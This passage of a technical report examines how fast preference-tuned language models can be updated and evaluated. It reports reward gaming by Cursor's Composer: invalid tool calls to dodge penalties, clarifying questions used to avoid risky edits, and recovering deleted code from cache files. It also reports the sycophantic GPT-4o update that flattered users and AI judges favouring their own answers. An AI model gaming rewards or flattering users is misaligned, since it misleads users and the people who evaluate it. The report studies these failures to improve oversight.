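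Bad settings can cancel the benefit of an update. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst left the model below its SFT starting point. The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to which settings were best. With the smallest model, the settings with the lowest loss gave the worst chat scores. The team therefore has to generate and judge answers from each candidate, which takes longer than reading the loss from the log.

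At about 3.1 GPU-hours each, nine runs on 10,000 pairs take 28 GPU-hours. Stopping the weak candidates early can reduce this. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. A team could run all nine candidates to that point and finish only the best two, for the equivalent of 4.1 full runs. This may work less well for small updates, because 10,000 pairs at 128 per step make only 78 steps, and the team would have to choose after 23.

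Evaluation can take as long as training. Mahadik and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments used 507 GPU-hours for training and 454 for evaluation, although the evaluation covered about ten checkpoints per run and used two AI judges. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, testing one model on all four tasks took 36 to 44 hours on one H100, longer than the three passes of DPO. A smaller batch of new pairs doesn't shorten evaluation, because a minor update can damage as many abilities as a major one.

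Equipment failures also cause delays. In *Olmo 3*, trying several learning rates for DPO on the 32-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours of running time, with 64 GPUs per run, but the work stretched over several days because the computing cluster was unstable. The reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to similar problems.

### The budget in calendar time

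For the worked example, a plausible budget looks like this:

| Stage | Work | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 20,000 answers from the current model | 0.6 GPU-hours at 5,000 tokens per second | Under an hour |
| Label 10,000 pairs | 333–833 person-hours | 5–12 working days with ten people |
| Train with nine settings | 28 GPU-hours | 3.5 hours on eight GPUs |
| Evaluate the nine models, with 500 human comparisons for the best | About 9 GPU-hours and 25 person-hours | About a day |
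| Release to a few users, then to everyone | Monitoring | Two days to several weeks |

The generation speed, the number of labellers and the time for release are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own figures. If RLHF takes five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO, the same set of training runs would take 18 to 35 hours with RLHF on eight GPUs. DPO would then save half a day to a day and a half in an update that takes roughly two weeks or more. That helps, but a team in a hurry would usually save more time by hiring extra labellers or finding a way to use fewer preference pairs.

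Training time matters more when nobody has to label by hand. If a 70-billion-parameter AI judge reads each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, it processes 20 million tokens, which takes about two GPU-hours by the same arithmetic. Collection, labelling, training and automatic tests can all fit into a day, so an extra day for reinforcement learning would double the cycle's length.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

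The fastest cycle that a company has described in any detail is Cursor's. The company updates Composer, the coding model in its editor, by reinforcement learning on signals from users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

- The editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint's work.
- Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
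- A training step adjusts all the model's weights.
- The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
- If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. The short cycle also keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

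Cursor compared Composer 1.5 with updated versions in an A/B test, which gives different users different models at the same time. Edits by the updated model stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It also responded with 10.3% less delay. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or margins of error. They also don't state how many cycles produced these gains, so readers can't tell from these figures how much the model improves in five hours.

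Composer learned to game its rewards in two ways. One involved tool calls, which the model often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

In the other case, part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. This was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often useful. If Cursor had left the reward unchanged, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

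The share of edits that users keep, a standard success measure, could fail to reveal this second problem or even rise because of it. Suppose a model makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which they keep 50%. Users keep 74 of the 100 edits, or 74%. If the model avoids half the hard edits, the share rises to 80%, although users now keep only 64 edits. Nothing suggests that Cursor's 2.28% arose in this way, but a team that tracks the share of edits kept should also track the number of edits.

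Few teams could copy this cycle. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches even when the data is on-policy. A product that writes 10,000 answers of 500 tokens a day takes 200 days to produce one billion tokens. Cursor also gets its feedback quickly, usually within an hour of suggesting an edit. It expects to wait longer as people give the model longer tasks.

The example also provides little evidence about DPO. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, and its speed comes from heavy traffic, automatic feedback and a fast route to release. Cursor also trained for much the same goals throughout, as Anthropic did in its weekly updates in 2022.

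Companies seem to have published little about such frequent updates since then. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which announces a later model, describes training on synthetic coding tasks but doesn't mention the five-hour cycle. It also reports reward gaming. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring.

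### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it was sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

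Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main reward's scores haven't changed.

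OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed by itself is uncertain.

Before release, the update generally did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results despite these concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

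The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of rating used in the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

The reversal was fairly quick:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Release begins |
| Friday 25 | Release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
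| Monday 28 | The return to the previous model begins, and takes about 24 hours |

The system prompt change reduced much of the harm within hours, before OpenAI restored the old model. Restoring it required no training because OpenAI had kept a copy. But people used the faulty model for several days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Release checks and rollback

Both companies trained on signals from users, and both models learned behaviour that scored well but wasn't what the company wanted. Before release, a team should therefore test for things that the reward doesn't measure. For an update that uses approval ratings, it could ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to agree with the wrong answer.

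The team also has to test the final combination of changes, even if each change has already passed on its own. People should talk to the model freely as well, because fixed tests cover only the problems someone thought of. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said concerns about personality, reliability or honesty could block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early test for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

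A test with real users can take longer than all the earlier stages. Suppose 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new model reduces that share by 3.13%, as Cursor's did, to about 9.7%. A team needs about 142,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A product with 10,000 conversations a day would need four weeks to collect both sets. A small team will often have to settle for detecting larger effects and rely more on direct comparisons of answers to the same prompts.

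Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a model does something harmful in one out of 1,000 conversations, a test with 500 independent conversations has a 39% chance of including at least one case. Releasing the update in steps, first to 1% of users and then to 10%, limits the number of people affected while the team gathers evidence.

To be able to return to the previous model, the team has to keep its checkpoint ready to run, along with its system prompt and software settings, because a prompt written to correct the new model may have odd effects on the old one. If the update is an unmerged LoRA adapter, the team may only need to switch back to the previous adapter. Before a switch is needed, the team should practise it and decide which results would trigger it and who can order it.

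Frequent updates make rollback more complicated. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to conclude that something was wrong. In that time, a team on a five-hour cycle could release nine more checkpoints, each trained partly on conversations with a faulty model. The team would then have to restore the last good checkpoint and also remove the data that the faulty versions produced, or the next round of training may bring the problem back. It should record which checkpoint wrote each answer, and keep at least one checkpoint older than the longest time a fault could plausibly go unnoticed.

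## Testing a claim of swift adaptation

Cursor's five hours cover a whole cycle from user feedback to release, while the 27 minutes in the worked example for 10,000 pairs cover a single training run. A company could describe either figure as the time its model takes to adapt. To judge such a claim, a reader needs answers to six questions:

- What did the update change? It could be all the weights, an adapter, a reward model or only the prompt. It also matters whether the update started from a model that already had preference tuning.
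- When did the clock start and stop? The most useful start is the decision to change the behaviour, and the most useful end is the release of a model that has passed its tests.
- How many new labels did the team use, who gave them, and how many old pairs went into the training as well?
- What target did the model reach? "Wins 60% of comparisons with the old model on new prompts" is a target, but "the loss fell" is not.
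- What did the model keep? This requires scores on earlier objectives and general abilities from before and after the update.
- How long would another method have taken to reach the same target?

The team should fix the target before training. Otherwise it can stop the clock at whatever point makes the result look best.

### What to compare the update with

The main comparison is with a model retrained from scratch on the old and new pairs together, because the update is meant to avoid this retraining. If some new pairs contradict old ones, the team should first remove the old pairs that no longer hold, because a model retrained on both would learn a compromise and make the update look better than it is.

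Two other comparisons are worth running. In the first, the team refits a reward model with the same new labels and trains the policy against it. The team should judge the result by the policy's answers rather than by how well the reward model fits the labels. That fit was a poor guide to the policy's quality on the control tasks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). The second comparison tests the old model with a new instruction in its prompt, because the speed of training hardly matters if the instruction alone reaches the target.

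Each method should get the same new labels, the same tests and a similar number of attempts to find good settings. The time each method takes can be compared only at the same quality. Suppose an update raises the win rate over the old model from 50% to 56% in one hour and then levels off, while retraining reaches 62% in ten hours. The update is a quick way to reach 56%, but it can't be called ten times as fast as retraining because it never reaches 62%.

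### Why a rising margin doesn't show changed behaviour

DPO training logs usually report the loss, the average margin in implicit reward, and the share of pairs with a positive margin. All three can look excellent while the model behaves almost as before. Suppose an assistant can answer a prompt in two ways, and the original model opens with an apology 99.9% of the time. After an update against apologies, it does so 95% of the time:

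| | Original model | Updated model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply without an apology (chosen) | 0.1% | 5% | 50 times as likely |
| Reply with an apology (rejected) | 99.9% | 95% | 0.95 times as likely |

With beta at 1 and the original model as the reference, the margin is the log of 50/0.95, or about 4. The implicit reward predicts a 98% preference for the reply without an apology, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.02. The pair counts as correct even though users still get an apology 19 times out of 20.

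Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general condition. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher than for the chosen one by $c$, the policy finds the chosen answer at least as likely only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the apology example, $c$ is the log of 999, or 6.9, so the loss on that pair would have to fall to 0.001 before the model left out the apology half the time.

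Chen and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. Margins rose on most pairs, but when held-out loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly by its own probabilities. This measure is somewhat harsh, because longer answers have lower probabilities and people often choose the longer answer. But averaging the probabilities per token didn't help much. On one dataset, four released chat models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly without averaging and 53–54% with it.

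They also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which they measured by having GPT-4 judge 500 answers. Early in training, the two rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still falling.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar results in a larger set of experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta and three losses. For DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation across model sizes because larger models did better on both measures, but none within a single size. When beta was too small to constrain the policy tightly, most of the largest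 models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. A team that trains until the loss stops improving may therefore train for longer and end up with a worse model.

A fall in the chosen answers' probability isn't a reliable sign either. In the same experiments, the win rate rose as that probability began to fall, and dropped only after it had fallen further. But sometimes the lost probability goes to harmful answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used preference pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. *SLIME*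 (2026) proposes a different loss that explicitly keeps the chosen answer likely. With any of these methods, the team has to count refusals in answers the model writes.

### Generated answers to unseen prompts

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue mathematically for using win rates. They require a measure to score an answer higher if people are more likely to prefer it, and to weight each answer by how often the model writes it. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both requirements. Accuracy on fixed pairs fails the second because the model may hardly ever write either answer. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by something other than the loss. The proof doesn't settle who should judge the answers.

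Testing on fixed pairs also misses mistakes that build on each other. A model writes one word at a time, so an odd opening can lead it into text unlike any answer in the pairs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that preference tuning may improve the ranking of curated answers while doing little to reduce these errors.

The test prompts must be new because a model can learn what to do on its training prompts without applying it to others. Chen and colleagues took their 500 prompts from the training data, so their win rates can't show whether the change carried over to new prompts. Asghari and colleagues kept 1,000 prompts for choosing settings and checkpoints and another 1,000 for the final scores. The second set matters because the best of many checkpoints will look better than it is on the prompts used to pick it.

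For the apology update, a team could write three sets of prompts: ordinary requests like those in the new pairs, requests on topics the pairs don't cover, and complaints from customers who deserve an apology. A model that never apologises would do well on the first two sets and badly on the third.

### Biases of AI judges

Few teams can pay people to compare thousands of answers, so a language model usually judges them instead. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, which is a problem because preference tuning often makes answers longer. An update that only taught the model to write more could look like a success.

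In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four AI judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although the average difference in length was only about 14 words. When the researchers forced all summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more facts.

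People also favor longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, reports a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. A team should report the average length of both models' answers and the win rate among pairs of similar length. If the new model wins 60% overall but only 50% when the lengths are close, most of its gain probably comes from writing more. When the update is meant to make answers shorter, the bias favors the old model, so the judge's instructions need to state the new preference.

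The judges also changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries and allowed no ties. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes models as overwhelmingly preferring the first option, but in Zarei and colleagues' tests the favoured position was usually the one next to the article, whether that was first or second. Running every comparison in both orders is therefore safer than correcting for an assumed preference for one position.

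If the verdict changes with the order of the answers, the team can count the pair as a tie. Ties pull the win rate towards 50%, so with ties on half the pairs and a 70% win rate on the rest, the overall figure is 60%. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion before deciding reduced the disagreement between orders by 44–65%. However, a judge that always picked the longer answer would also be consistent, so consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are right, and the team also needs people to judge a sample of the same pairs.

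Some judges favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) mentions "preference leakage", a bias towards particular families of models. If an AI model labelled the new pairs, a different model, preferably from another developer, should judge the result.

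### How many comparisons the test needs

Even an unbiased judge will produce a win rate above 50% by luck about half the time when two models are equally good. The number of comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of $p$ is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40, the denominator is 0.05, and $n$ is about 780.

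| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |

With 500 comparisons, as in Chen and colleagues' test, the chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% is only about 61%. The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent. Judging one pair in both orders therefore counts as one comparison, and 780 answers to 100 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 780 prompts.

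Comparing two updated models directly is more efficient than comparing each with the old model. If one beats the old model 55% of the time and the other 50%, telling them apart takes about 1,560 comparisons per model, assuming each model is tested on a separate set of prompts.

A claim that an update is as good as retraining needs a different test, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample. Suppose the updated model wins 49% of 780 comparisons with the retrained one. The 95% margin of error is 3.5 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be from 45.5% to 52.5%. The update passes if the team decided beforehand that anything above 45% was close enough. With a limit of 48%, the team would need more comparisons.

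### Reversing an earlier preference

New pairs that extend what the model already does make an easy test. For a harder one, the team can train the model to reverse a preference it learned in an earlier round. It helps to pick a behaviour that a simple program can count, such as apologising, so that the result doesn't depend on a judge. The team measures the share of replies with an apology after 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 new pairs, and checks that unrelated behaviour stays the same. It should also record which reference model it used, since using the last checkpoint as the reference can leave the reversal incomplete.

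The original model, from before the earlier round of preference tuning, should be trained on the same new pairs. If it reaches the target after 1,000 pairs and the tuned model needs 2,000, the earlier round has doubled the number of pairs needed.

The direction of the reversal may matter too. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of one behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the first behaviour were better at it initially, but their performance fell faster after a small amount of the opposite training. The decline then slowed.

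Ji and colleagues explain this as a pull back towards what the model learned in pretraining, which uses far more data. They call the quick return "rebound" and found that it was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples.

They also describe "resistance", a tendency to keep the pretrained behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker. They saved three checkpoints from a fine-tuning run and trained them on each other's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two losses are measured on different texts, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may just be easier to predict.

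All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so DPO may behave differently. Still, they are a reason to run the reversal both ways, from apologising to not apologising and back, because a quick change in one direction may only mean that the model has returned to earlier behaviour.

### Several updates in a row

A model that adapts quickly once may be slower the fifth time. To test this, a team can run five updates in a row with different preferences and record how many labels each update needs to reach the same win rate. After every round, the team should repeat the tests for all earlier rounds and check how varied the answers are, since Roe and colleagues saw sentence length collapse by the fourth round. A slow fifth round could also mean the fifth preference is hard to learn, so the team should train a separate copy of the original model on each batch as a control.

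Bhandari and colleagues trained every objective both first and second, so their results allow a small version of this check. Training on helpfulness pairs raised the helpfulness margin by 0.731 when it came first and by 0.791 when it followed a round on harmlessness. The gain was larger in second place in seven of the eight cases. The exception was harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gain was 14.1 in first place and 11.9 in second. One earlier round therefore didn't generally make the margin harder to raise.

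An earlier round of training could make a later target harder to reach. Harmlessness training had lowered accuracy on the helpfulness pairs to 38.1%. From that lower starting point, the helpfulness round raised it to 57.8%, compared with 66.1% when helpfulness came first. Testing only two rounds also can't show whether a model becomes harder to change after ten.

### The protocol applied to five cases

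None of these five cases compares an update with retraining from scratch after people have changed their minds. The periodic schedule used by Asghari and colleagues comes closest.

| Case | Change in preferences | New labels and time | Written answers to new prompts | Earlier behaviour kept | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General claim for DPO | Not tested | Not given for an update | First round of tuning only | Not tested | PPO, in a first round |
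| Sequential DPO, Bhandari and colleagues | New objectives, no reversal | Up to 9,000 pairs a round on HH-RLHF; measured in steps, not hours | No, fixed answers only | Tested for the earlier objective | The base model, not retraining |
| Google DeepMind's online RLHF, Asghari and colleagues | Not tested | Under 20,000 simulated choices; no hours | Yes, scored by the simulator that gave the labels | Not tested | Offline training and periodic retraining |
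| Cursor | Not tested | Billions of tokens; about five hours a cycle | Yes, with real users | Checked before each release | The previous model, not retraining |
| FSPO | New users, but nobody who changed their mind | Up to eight pairs per user; long training beforehand | Yes, with an AI judge and 50 people | Weights don't change for a new user | Ordinary IPO and plain prompting, with an AI judge |
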